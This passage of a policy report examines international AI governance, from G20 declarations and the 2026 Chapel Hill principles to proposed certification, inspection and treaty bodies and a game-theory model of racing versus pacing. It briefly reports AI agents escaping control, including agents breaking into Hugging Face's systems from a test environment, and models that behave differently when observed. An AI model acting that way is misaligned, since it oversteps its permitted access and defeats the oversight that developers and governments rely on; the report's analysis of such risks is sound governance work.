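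At Rio in November 2024, the G20 leaders repeated most of the New Delhi wording, added a mention of generative AI and recognised the UN's role in international cooperation. They reaffirmed UNESCO's recommendation on ethics and the G20's own AI principles, but did not adopt the clause on overriding dangerous systems that the OECD had added to its principles in May 2024.

The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit of November 2025. The leaders who attended adopted a declaration by consensus despite American attempts to stop it, according to Free Press Journal's *G20 Summit 2025* (2025). allAfrica's *What Africa Stands to Gain from the Historic G20 Leaders' Declaration* (2025) adds that Argentina also opposed the text. So the G20 can produce a declaration without the United States, but such a declaration has little value on frontier AI because the United States has authority over most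 of the leading developers.

Most of what the G20 leaders added on AI at Johannesburg concerned access. They welcomed an AI for Africa Initiative and encouraged wider access to computing power, training and good data on the continent. They also repeated the list of matters that "must be addressed", which had grown by one item since New Delhi.

The AI passages in the New Delhi, Rio and Johannesburg declarations do not mention biological weapons, AI-enabled cyberattacks or loss of control. The G7's code of conduct, issued about seven weeks after the New Delhi declaration, covers the first two risks and models that copy themselves. All seven G7 countries belong to the G20, yet the two later G20 declarations mention none of these risks.

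### The American presidency

The United States took over the presidency in December 2025 and began to shorten the agenda. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, quotes two delegates who attended a drafting session in Washington at the end of June. They said the Americans wanted to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender, and to focus on immigration, crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". One complained that the hosts regarded the summit as a pretty backdrop for a photograph of Trump and Xi. Both delegates were anonymous and evidently annoyed, so their account may be one-sided.

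AI stayed on the agenda as an opportunity. The cover of Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a book of articles by the leaders, lists three themes: growth, affordable energy and innovation through technology. It describes the third as "Supporting super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone".

The Trump administration often uses "super intelligence" where others would write "artificial intelligence". The U.S. Department of Commerce published *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) on a website that lists "Super Intelligence" as an issue, next to space commerce and semiconductors. This is confusing because researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses humans at almost everything, and many of them fear it. An American official who promises to support super intelligence may only mean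 helping factories adopt chatbots. The texts the G20's ministers agreed on in September still use "Artificial Intelligence".

On 1 September, as those ministers gathered in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official said that Washington would press them not to establish new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, argues that the request was effective because it was about procedure. The Americans were trying to prevent the creation of any body that could write rules, whatever the rules might be. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. Three weeks later, its AI minister told the G7 about a technology stability board, the sort of body that Washington opposed.

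### What the ministers agreed at Chapel Hill

The two-day meeting produced a ministerial statement, the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies and a set of objectives on skills and jobs. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) quotes Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, as saying that "all 20 countries" had agreed. He may have been using the group's name loosely, since the G20 has 21 members. Trump had said the previous November that he would not invite South Africa to Miami, and all three texts are in the name of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", which would be accurate even if a member were absent.

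China and Russia agreed, and so did the EU, which has the kind of binding AI law that the US dislikes. One sentence in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) helps to explain why. In it, the ministers call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" when they govern emerging technologies, but leave room for international discussions. The US could read this as a rejection of global governance, China and Russia as protection from American standards, and the EU as permission to keep its AI Act.

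In the principles, the ministers preferred existing regulators "where appropriate", which discourages new regulatory bodies for AI without ruling them out. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that the principles urge countries to avoid creating new ones, but the text contains no such clause. The Americans therefore got less than they had asked for, and a government can still set up an AI agency without contradicting anything it signed.

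The table compares the Chapel Hill texts with the principles of 2019 on four points.

| Subject | AI Principles, 2019 | Chapel Hill texts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle" | Technology should be "secure" and "trustworthy"; the word "safety" appears once, for a type of data |
| Managing risk | AI actors should manage risk continuously, in every phase | Governments should allow supervised trials with some rules lifted and "appropriate risk management" |
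| Regulation | Governments should adapt their rules to encourage innovation and competition (only noted) | Existing rules for each sector come first; new rules should cover only novel problems; regulators should weigh the cost of delay |
| International cooperation | Governments should "actively cooperate" and promote global technical standards (only noted) | Cooperation is voluntary, and members keep their sovereignty |

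Safety has almost disappeared from the statement by the G20 (2026) ministers, where the word occurs only in a sentence about using AI to compare "safety, performance, simulation, and testing data" when countries trade goods. "Secure" is not a full substitute, because a model can be protected from theft and tampering and still do something dangerous by itself.

The ministers did not set a safety standard, and instead affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Consumers can judge which writing assistant suits them, but they cannot see how an AI company's agents behave in internal tests. If an agent escapes, most of the harm may fall on people who never bought anything. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face was not involved as a customer.

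The clauses on risk have a similar weakness. The ministers want faster approval for pilot projects because supervised environments "carry lower risk". This is sensible for delivery drones, since a drone that crashes in an empty field hurts nobody, but testing a frontier model can itself cause harm. The July breach began inside a test environment that OpenAI had built, less than two months before the ministers met.

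The change on regulation is smaller than the headlines suggested, because the 2019 text already favoured innovation. The ministers added that regulators should consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption". For example, a government that holds back a model for three months should count the drug discoveries lost in the meantime. This is fair, and regulators often neglect such losses, but the ministers did not include a matching clause on the harm from releasing a model too early.

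A government that wants to regulate frontier models could still cite the Carolina Principles in support. The ministers accepted new regulation for "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". Kratsios gave the example of drone deliveries, which needed new rules because nobody had designed aviation law for them. Loss of control fits the ministers' description even better. A medical regulator can check an AI system that reads X-rays, and a bank supervisor can check one that approves loans, but few countries have a regulator for a model that its developer is still training and using only internally.

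The two sets of principles also have different purposes, so the comparison is a little unfair to the newer one. The ministers of 2019 mostly described how developers should behave, while those of 2026 advised governments on how to promote technology in general. The G20 did not repeal the AI Principles, but the ministers "acknowledge" them in their statement and in the skills objectives of the G20 (2026), which in diplomatic language is weaker than "reaffirmed", the word leaders had used at each of the three previous summits.

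Some attendees at Chapel Hill did raise the danger. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission said that governments should prepare together for attacks by rogue AI models, but acknowledged that agreement among so many countries was hard. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, advised governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and not "theoretical and hypothetical harm". His distinction is useful for most products, because their makers can learn from early accidents, but for a catastrophe it means waiting until the damage is done. There had also been real cases of escaped agents by September.

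Sam Altman also attended and, according to The Star, supported the American call for a hands-off approach. Three weeks later he warned the Security Council that humanity could lose control of the future to AI. The two positions are just about compatible if he wants light rules for ordinary uses and strict ones for the most capable models, but at the G20 he argued only for the light rules.

### The Miami summit

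The leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami. The Star reported in September that they would be asked to adopt the Carolina Principles formally. They probably will, since their ministers have already agreed and no member would have to change a law. PoliticsHome reports that the summit is expected to be "slimmed-down" and "unusual" because the administration is sceptical of such meetings. *Finale in Miami* (Brozus, 2026), a paper from a German foreign policy institute, calls the whole American presidency of the G20 disruptive.

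If the leaders adopted the principles, the effect would be greater than the principles' legal status suggests. Stan points out that national governments cite G20 language when they act at home. If a Brazilian minister proposed a licensing system for frontier models in 2027, opponents could object that Brazil's president had agreed to rely on existing rules. The minister could cite the exception for novel problems, but would be starting on the defensive.

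An agreement on catastrophic risk at Miami would be very surprising. At most, the summit seems likely to produce a sentence or two on security, or an arrangement between Trump and Xi. Trump's article in the summit book is titled "Our future is very, very bright", while Xi's is titled "We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance", so Xi at least wants to discuss the subject.

### Britain's promise for 2027

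Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council in September that controlling AI would be at the heart of that presidency, ABC News reported. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, put AI first, ahead of climate, in the title of his article for the summit book.

The British government made AI a priority only recently. In November 2025, Keir Starmer's government announced that it would host the G20 and promised to concentrate on growth, trade and investment (*Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*). Shortly before Andy Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that Burnham and his advisers did not see AI as "a priority in itself" and were fitting it into their plans for decentralisation and public services. The American ban on foreign users and the July breach gave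 any British government good reasons to reconsider, so the new commitment may well be sincere. But a recession or a war could easily displace a priority that is only a few months old.

Britain will control the agenda but will still need American consent for any agreed text. Its best chance of getting that consent is probably to build on what the United States has already signed. At Chapel Hill the ministers agreed to promote "performance-based and outcome-oriented standards, including international standards", and "advance measurement science for AI". Britain could present a common test for whether an agent tries to escape its sandbox as a contribution to measurement science, and a shared definition of a serious incident as a technical standard. Neither requires a new organisation, and Britain's AI Security Institute already has experience of testing for sandbox escape.

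The next host, South Korea, may continue the work. It takes over in 2028 (IISD, 2025), and its president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the Security Council's debate on AI in 2025. Two consecutive hosts interested in the subject would give the G20 more continuity on AI safety than it has ever had.

### The case for the G20 as the main forum

The G20's main attraction is that both leading AI powers belong to it. With only 21 members, it is also small enough for real negotiation, unlike the General Assembly. Its summits bring together presidents and prime ministers, who can overrule a trade ministry that wants faster AI and a defence ministry that wants secrecy.

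Supporters can also point to the G20's successful response to the 2008 financial crisis. Leaders began meeting as the G20 that year, and at their London summit in April 2009 they pledged more than a trillion dollars to stabilise markets and prevent a deeper recession, according to The London Weekly. At the Rio summit 15 years later, leaders were still proud that the group had been "born out of financial and economic crises" and had overcome them together.

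The precedent is relevant because governments in 2009 faced a problem structured like an AI race. When one country spends money to revive its economy, some of the benefit goes to foreign exporters, so each government would rather let the others spend. All of them do better if they all spend, and a summit let them promise to do so at the same time. Similarly, each AI power would rather let its rival slow down first.

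But the leaders of 2009 had several advantages over those now dealing with AI. The financial crisis was already destroying jobs in their own countries, so they didn't need persuading that it was real. Anyone could check a government's budget to see whether it had kept its word. And much of the money went through the IMF, which had the staff to lend it. An AI catastrophe has not happened, outsiders cannot easily see what a laboratory is training, and no organisation has staff ready to carry out the G20's decisions. Governing catastrophic risk means acting before a disaster, though the G20 might well act quickly after one, as it did in 2009.

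The G20 also lacks continuity because it has no permanent staff. In four years its main focus in AI has moved from digital services for the public under India to inequality under Brazil, African development under South Africa and deregulation under the United States. An AI agreement would need people to collect incident reports between summits, whichever country held the presidency.

An agreement on frontier AI that the United States or China opposed would achieve little in any forum, whatever the voting rule, so the need for consensus is a weaker objection to working through the G20 than it seems. The damage comes from how members have reached consensus, which for seven years has been by asking for almost nothing. They received full marks for the New Delhi promise but have not agreed to any measure against loss of control.

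For that reason, the wording of whatever Britain negotiates in 2027 will matter more than the number of leaders who sign it. If members promise to "promote cooperation on AI safety", they will all comply without changing anything they do. They could instead promise to tell one another within three days whenever an AI agent in their territory has operated outside its developer's control. A government could break that promise, and the others might find out. The G20 has never agreed to anything like this on AI, and the United States and China would both have to accept it. If they did, the G20 would be a good place to announce the deal, but another body would have to receive the reports.

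## Proposals for a stronger international body, and their precedents

The leaders who signed the Call for Control in September 2026 asked the UN's members to explore a new institution, but said little about how it would work. Researchers had been publishing more detailed designs since 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed eight jobs for international bodies and divided them among four hypothetical organisations: a commission to assess the evidence, a governance organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre.

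The functions of an international body most relevant to catastrophic risk are assessing evidence, setting standards, certifying or inspecting, and limiting development. A government gives up almost no control when it lets scientists write a report, but a great deal when it lets an international body decide what its companies may train.

Nearly all the proposals borrow from existing bodies. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. That is true, but states accepted each of those arrangements for particular reasons, not all of which apply to AI.

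### Assessing evidence: the climate panel

Governments nominate the scientists who write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Ho and colleagues report that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. When governments approve the summary, they can only make changes consistent with the scientists' full report.

Governments accepted this because they could influence the summary and because the panel could not tell them what to do. The approval process also makes it awkward for a government to dispute the summary's findings later, since its own officials agreed to every sentence in it.

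An AI panel has less evidence to draw on than the IPCC, which can use a century of climate measurements. Ho and colleagues found that there was little research on the risks of advanced AI and that experts disagreed deeply. The IPCC also takes years to complete each assessment, which is too slow for AI. Ho and colleagues therefore suspected that a smaller and less formal panel might do better, and the UN's Scientific Panel partly follows that suggestion.

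The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has one advantage over the two better-known precedents. It has its own scientific panel, and its members must review their limits at least every four years in the light of the latest evidence. By contrast, no government has to act when the UN's AI experts publish a report.

### Setting standards: finance without treaties

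The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has a charter but no treaty. Its members submit to peer review, in which officials from other countries examine how well a member has carried out an agreed standard and publish what they find. A bad review is embarrassing and may worry investors. Governments accepted peer review because they had learned in the 2008 crisis that another country's badly run banks could wreck their own economies, and because they kept the final say over their laws.

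The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, puts more pressure on countries. It has 40 recommendations, and its reviewers check whether a country has laws to meet them and whether those laws work. A country with serious gaps goes on a public "grey" or "black" list. Banks elsewhere then examine its payments more closely or stop dealing with it, so the country loses business even without a fine.

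*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that 76 percent of countries complied with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. It adds that it is hard to tell how much money laundering this prevented. Many non-member countries also follow the recommendations because they see doing so as in their interest.

Canada's proposed technology stability board is based on the FSB. An older plan would have given the job to the G20 itself. *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach, 2022), a policy brief written for Saudi Arabia's 2020 G20 presidency, proposed a permanent committee with its own charter and two chairs who would change every year. Heads of government would sit on it with representatives of companies and civil society. It would track AI risks,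 issue early warnings, find gaps between existing rules and help prepare treaties, but it would have no power to enforce anything.

They saw that G20 members might refuse even this, so they suggested starting with a voluntary forum that would meet regularly and require no reform. Their agenda included unintended system failures, which was far-sighted for 2020. A permanent committee would have given the G20 some of the continuity on AI that it lacks. But the G20 has created neither body, and in 2026 its American hosts tried to stop it from creating new ones.

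The FATF approach relies on banks, because dirty money has to pass through them and they fear their own regulators. Customers have no similar reason to avoid an unsafe AI model, particularly if it is cheap and the harm would fall on someone else. The pressure also works best on small countries. In 2016 FATF reviewers found the United States non-compliant on identifying who really owns companies, but FATF never put it on the grey list. An AI body that could embarrass small countries such as Malta, but not the United States or China, would have little effect on frontier models.

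### Certifying countries: the aviation model

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency that sets minimum safety standards for flying. Its auditors examine how well each government supervises its airlines and airports, and ICAO publishes the results. Only its members can ground an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet the ICAO minimum.

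States had good reasons to agree on aviation standards, because their international airlines needed to land abroad and no government wanted badly maintained foreign aircraft over its cities. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding convention in little more than a month. According to Trager and colleagues, the number of accidents worldwide fell from 41 that year to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Much of this improvement must be due to better engineering, which common standards helped to spread.

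Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) along the same lines. It would certify countries rather than companies, so that foreign inspectors would not have to enter the leading laboratories, where they might learn secrets. It would cover only civilian AI because, they argue, arms control is slower and more likely to fail.

Suppose that Norland, an imaginary country, has one frontier developer, which sells its model throughout Europe. The system could work like this:

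1. The IAIO sets a standard. To earn a certificate, a country must license every training run above 10^24 operations, every company that carries out such runs and every data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
2. Norland puts the standard into law. Before training begins, the developer must tell the national regulator what data and hardware it will use, and it or an outside tester must evaluate the risks. The regulator checks that the training really happens on the declared hardware. Data centres must turn away unlicensed customers.
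3. IAIO auditors visit the regulator. They find that the law is adequate but that the regulator has four employees, has never refused a licence and has overlooked a data centre with 3,000 chips.
4. The IAIO gives Norland a year to improve and offers to send experts. ICAO did something similar for Kyrgyzstan after an audit in 2016, when specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.
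5. Norland does nothing and loses its certificate. Certified countries must now refuse any product with Norland's AI in its supply chain. This shuts out the model and also, for example, cars whose navigation software depends on it. Other countries may stop selling Norland advanced chips as well.
6. The carmakers complain to their government, which hires more inspectors, licenses the data centre and asks for another audit.

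The two numerical thresholds in the standard fit together. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip when Trager and colleagues were writing, can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training. For 1,000 of them:

training time = 10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A data centre just large enough to need a licence could therefore complete, in about a month, a training run that also needs one. A developer might try to avoid the licence requirement by splitting a run among several small data centres, so regulators would have to share what they know about the data centres' customers.

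The design's best feature is that a country must write the import ban into its own laws before it can be certified. Punishing a rule-breaker usually also hurts the country that does it, so each government waits for another to act. Here the ban would apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing it. Trager and colleagues also think the ban would be legal, because world trade rules allow restrictions that protect life or national security if they are not disguised protectionism, though Norland would probably challenge it in court anyway.

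An import ban is harder to enforce for AI than for aviation, because officials can turn back an aircraft but cannot easily stop a download or tell which model wrote part of a program. Once programmers everywhere use AI, almost every product will have AI in its supply chain. An import ban also will not stop an agent that has escaped from a laboratory in Norland, although proper licensing might have prevented the escape.

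Market size is a more serious problem. Norland needs its customers more than they need it, but this is not true of the United States. In June 2026 the other G7 governments were pleading for access to American models, so it is hard to imagine them banning those models because an auditor found fault with American regulators. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key country left, others might follow until only a weaker agreement remained.

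### Inspecting: the nuclear bargain

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 and is best known for checking compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. Inspectors compare a country's records with what they find on site, and in many countries they may also take environmental samples. The agency can report violations to the Security Council.

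The nuclear powers did not want more countries to get nuclear weapons. Other countries wanted reactors and some assurance that their neighbours were not building weapons, and outside inspections gave them that assurance. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared these to lift inspections, which would be less convincing if the building's owner carried them out.

Computing power is AI's nearest equivalent to uranium. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national regulation, backed by an agreement to stop the spread of advanced chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests building some of the checking into the chips, which could confirm that their owner was following the rules without revealing what the owner was working on. Inspectors would visit only when someone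 disputed the result.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) breaks the inspectors' task into three parts: finding the chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and checking that safety test results are genuine. The last part has no real nuclear counterpart, because some AI models behave differently when they are being observed.

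An exact copy of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would fail for AI, because the treaty makes inspections compulsory only for countries without nuclear weapons. The AI version would inspect every country except the United States and China, where most of the danger is. Access to the technology, which the nuclear treaty offers in return, would also be a less attractive reward, because neither country needs permission to obtain advanced AI.

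*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) describes other weaknesses. Permanent members of the Security Council can protect themselves and their allies from punishment. The IAEA relied partly on intelligence services and whistleblowers to uncover secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the IAEA works only with the consent of states and cannot enforce anything by itself, and that an AI version would have the same problem.

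*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the literature, reports that sceptics also argue that governments do not agree about AI as they did about the bomb after 1945. But the nuclear consensus formed more slowly than that comparison implies. An American plan for international control of atomic energy failed in the 1940s, and three countries had the bomb by the time the IAEA opened. The UN's Advisory Body was right in 2024 that the nuclear model fits AI poorly, but the slow start in the 1940s is a weak reason not to try to create an international body for AI.

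A smaller part of the nuclear system may be easier to copy. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges countries to warn others about radiation that may cross borders. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. They could agree so fast because it required only warnings, and because radiation is hard to hide. Swedish workers had detected the fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted the accident. An escaped AI agent leaves no fallout for other countries to detect, so a similar AI convention would depend more on whistleblowers and on the victims of attacks.

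### Limiting development: the draft treaties

Other researchers think inspection would be useless without limits to enforce. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early draft treaty based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. The most complete draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has warned about AI for many years.

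The United States and China would lead the agreement through a council that could later admit other countries. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would only require a licence. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

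To enforce this, member countries would track down existing AI chips using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and surprise inspections. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold but about five years to reach the upper one. A determined cheat would therefore need many sites, which would be harder to hide than one.

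Limits on chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. Ho and colleagues wrote that the cost of training a model to a given standard was falling about tenfold every two years. If better algorithms alone kept up that pace, in four years a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 10^26 today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research.

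Restricting research is the most troubling part of the plan, because governments would have to police ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might do this, and finds that it would help them that few people can advance the frontier and that those people need a lot of computing power to test their ideas. But the paper doesn't settle exactly what would be illegal.

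Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the agreement they propose, because nuclear regulators already take strict precautions against far smaller dangers. They also think that an American pause without China would gain only about six months. They acknowledge that under the agreement the world would miss out on useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets and some governments might abuse their new powers. They also acknowledge that the political will for it did not yet exist.

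The argument depends mainly on how likely AI is to kill everyone. Giving up a great deal to prevent that makes sense for someone who puts the chance at 10 percent, but not for someone who puts it at one in a million. The proposed limit would also require companies to stop a kind of training they already do routinely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly four times as much training as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins.

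Other drafts are less demanding. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national safety institutes would audit large training runs and could pause them. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a post about the proposal, explains that the treaty is aimed at loss of control over AI and would have to include the United States and China. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from a Canadian think tank, would have governments agree on general aims first and add detailed protocols later. Governments took this approach to the ozone layer, with a 1985 convention that contained no limits and a 1987 protocol that did. One of the AI protocols could start with a core group of countries and create a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to monitor standards, a joint laboratory and a way to settle disputes.

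Campaigners became more insistent in 2026. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention as the first binding treaty on AI. The convention shows that governments will sign a treaty on AI, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, leaves out national defence and sets no limit on how capable a model may be.

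Countries can also leave treaties. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington naval treaty of 1922, and in 2002 the United States withdrew from its 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union on missile defences. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses objectives and exit, and cites both treaties. A country that left an AI treaty could resume training at once if it still had its chips, so negotiators would need to decide in advance who keeps them.

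### The summits and the network of institutes

While researchers designed new institutions, governments tried a looser form of cooperation. In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, the EU and 26 other countries signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also backed the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report. Getting the United States and China to sign the same warning was an achievement, but the declaration did not require either country to act.

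The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most specific promises of the series. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks in which they would define the level of risk they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. These commitments are stronger than anything in the G7's code of conduct, and they cover companies that never filed a Hiroshima report. But each company set its own threshold and judged whether its own models exceeded it.

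The word "safety" was gone from the title by the Paris summit of February 2025, which was called the AI Action Summit. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The two allies had nearly opposite reasons for refusing, so a stronger text might have won Britain's support but made American consent even less likely.

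India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration, which relied on voluntary measures. As the summits moved away from catastrophic risk, they had grown larger and participants had found it easier to agree. The summits have no permanent staff, and each host chooses the theme, much as in the G7 and the G20.

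Their most lasting result is probably a network of government institutes that test AI models. It builds on a statement that governments issued in Seoul on 21 May 2024, according to the Australian Department of Industry, and began work that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (AI Security Institute, 2026); China is not a member.

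In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of the word "safety". The UK government said the new focus reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change very probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, and US membership matters more to the network's usefulness than a better name.

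The network's work is narrow but necessary. Two institutes can get different results from the same model if one lets it work for an hour and the other for a day, or if only one gives it internet access. Until institutes agree on methods, a treaty cannot sensibly refer to a "dangerous" result. Members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, to discuss how to evaluate models. The network cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay its release.

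### Which body could do each job

The UN's Scientific Panel is the best place to assess evidence, since it already exists and governments cannot edit its findings. The main objection is that it relies on voluntary disclosure, whereas some national institutes test models before release. The institutes could give the Panel their non-sensitive results, but it would still miss the most alarming results, which are likely to be secret.

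For standards, the network of institutes could write the tests and the G20 could adopt them, as it does with the FSB's work on banks. Both the United States and China would then have a say. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race*, sees nine years of consistent cooperation on AI in the G20's documents. However, those documents contain no commitment on loss of control, and China might reject tests written by a network it does not belong to. The network would be wise to invite Chinese experts before it finishes the tests.

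The G7 could adopt standards sooner. But Alden, a professor of international relations at the London School of Economics, notes that critics already complain of "club governance" in the G7's Hiroshima code and warn that outsiders could form rival organisations. A body started by a few countries can still gain wide support, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) did. It began in the G7, and nearly every country has now promised to follow its standards.

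Certification needs a new organisation, since none of the four bodies has the staff or the authority for it. The G7 would be the most practical founder, if other countries could join on equal terms. The IMF could then mention the results in its reviews of members' economies, as it already does with controls on money laundering, so that finance ministers would notice them. Founding the organisation would be difficult because the United States would have to help create it, and its most important task would be auditing the United States. Inspecting laboratories would be harder still, and should probably wait until certification had shown whether national regulators could be trusted.

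Only the United States and China can start to limit development. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the two countries use the AI talks they had planned for that September to discuss ways of slowing down together. If they ever agreed on a limit, the Security Council could make it binding on every country, and neither would have a reason to use its veto. The other 191 members of the UN would then have to obey limits set by the two countries that had gained most from developing AI without them. Many countries without nuclear weapons have made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than fifty years, though nearly all have stayed in it.

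## What stands in the way of agreement on catastrophic risk

### Rivalry

In his last speech to the General Assembly's annual debate, on 22 September 2026, Guterres urged "responsible pacing" in AI development. Trump, speaking the same day, rejected any international scheme for governing AI. Aguirre (2026) recorded both positions in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI.

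The main argument for Trump's position is that a country that slows down alone loses its lead and makes the world little safer, because its rival carries on. Many people who are alarmed by AI accept this argument, but it depends on how dangerous racing is.

Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to race or to pace, which means developing AI only as fast as safeguards allow. If both pace, each gains 3. If one races alone, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. If both race, each gains 2, because neither gets ahead. A catastrophe costs each of them 20, whichever of them causes it. So:

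a state's payoff = its gain − 20 × the added risk of catastrophe

At the lower level of risk in the table, the added risk is 2 percent if one state races and 4 percent if both do. At the higher level, it is 8 and 10 percent.

| A state's payoff | Both pace | It races alone | The other races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 3 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Higher risk | 3 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 0 |

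At the lower risk, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 3.6 instead of 3 if the other paces, and 1.2 instead of 0.6 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1.2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. A promise to pace would not help by itself, because each state would gain by breaking it.

At the higher risk, a state that is sure the other will pace does better by pacing too, getting 3 rather than 2.4. If it expects the other to race, it does better by racing, getting 0 rather than −0.6. Each state is now willing to keep a promise to pace but afraid of being the only one that does. Pacing becomes the better response to pacing once the risk from a single racer passes 5 percent, because the expected loss (5 percent of 20) then exceeds the extra 1 that a state gains by racing alone.

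Evidence can therefore change what governments want to do, which is a good reason to have a scientific panel even if it cannot make recommendations. But the evidence will change very little unless both Washington and Beijing believe it. If one government puts the risks at 8 and 10 percent and the other puts them at 2 and 4 percent, the less worried government will race, and the more worried one will race too because it expects this.

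Once both states believe the higher figures, they still need confidence in each other, which verification can provide. With risks of 8 and 10 percent, a state does better to pace if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. With risks of 6 and 8 percent, it would have to be more than 75 percent sure. So the more dangerous racing looks, the less reliable verification needs to be.

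Fast checks can help even at the lower risk. If a state cheats, is caught halfway through, and then faces a rival that also races, the cheater's average payoff is 2.4, less than the 3 it would have received by pacing throughout.

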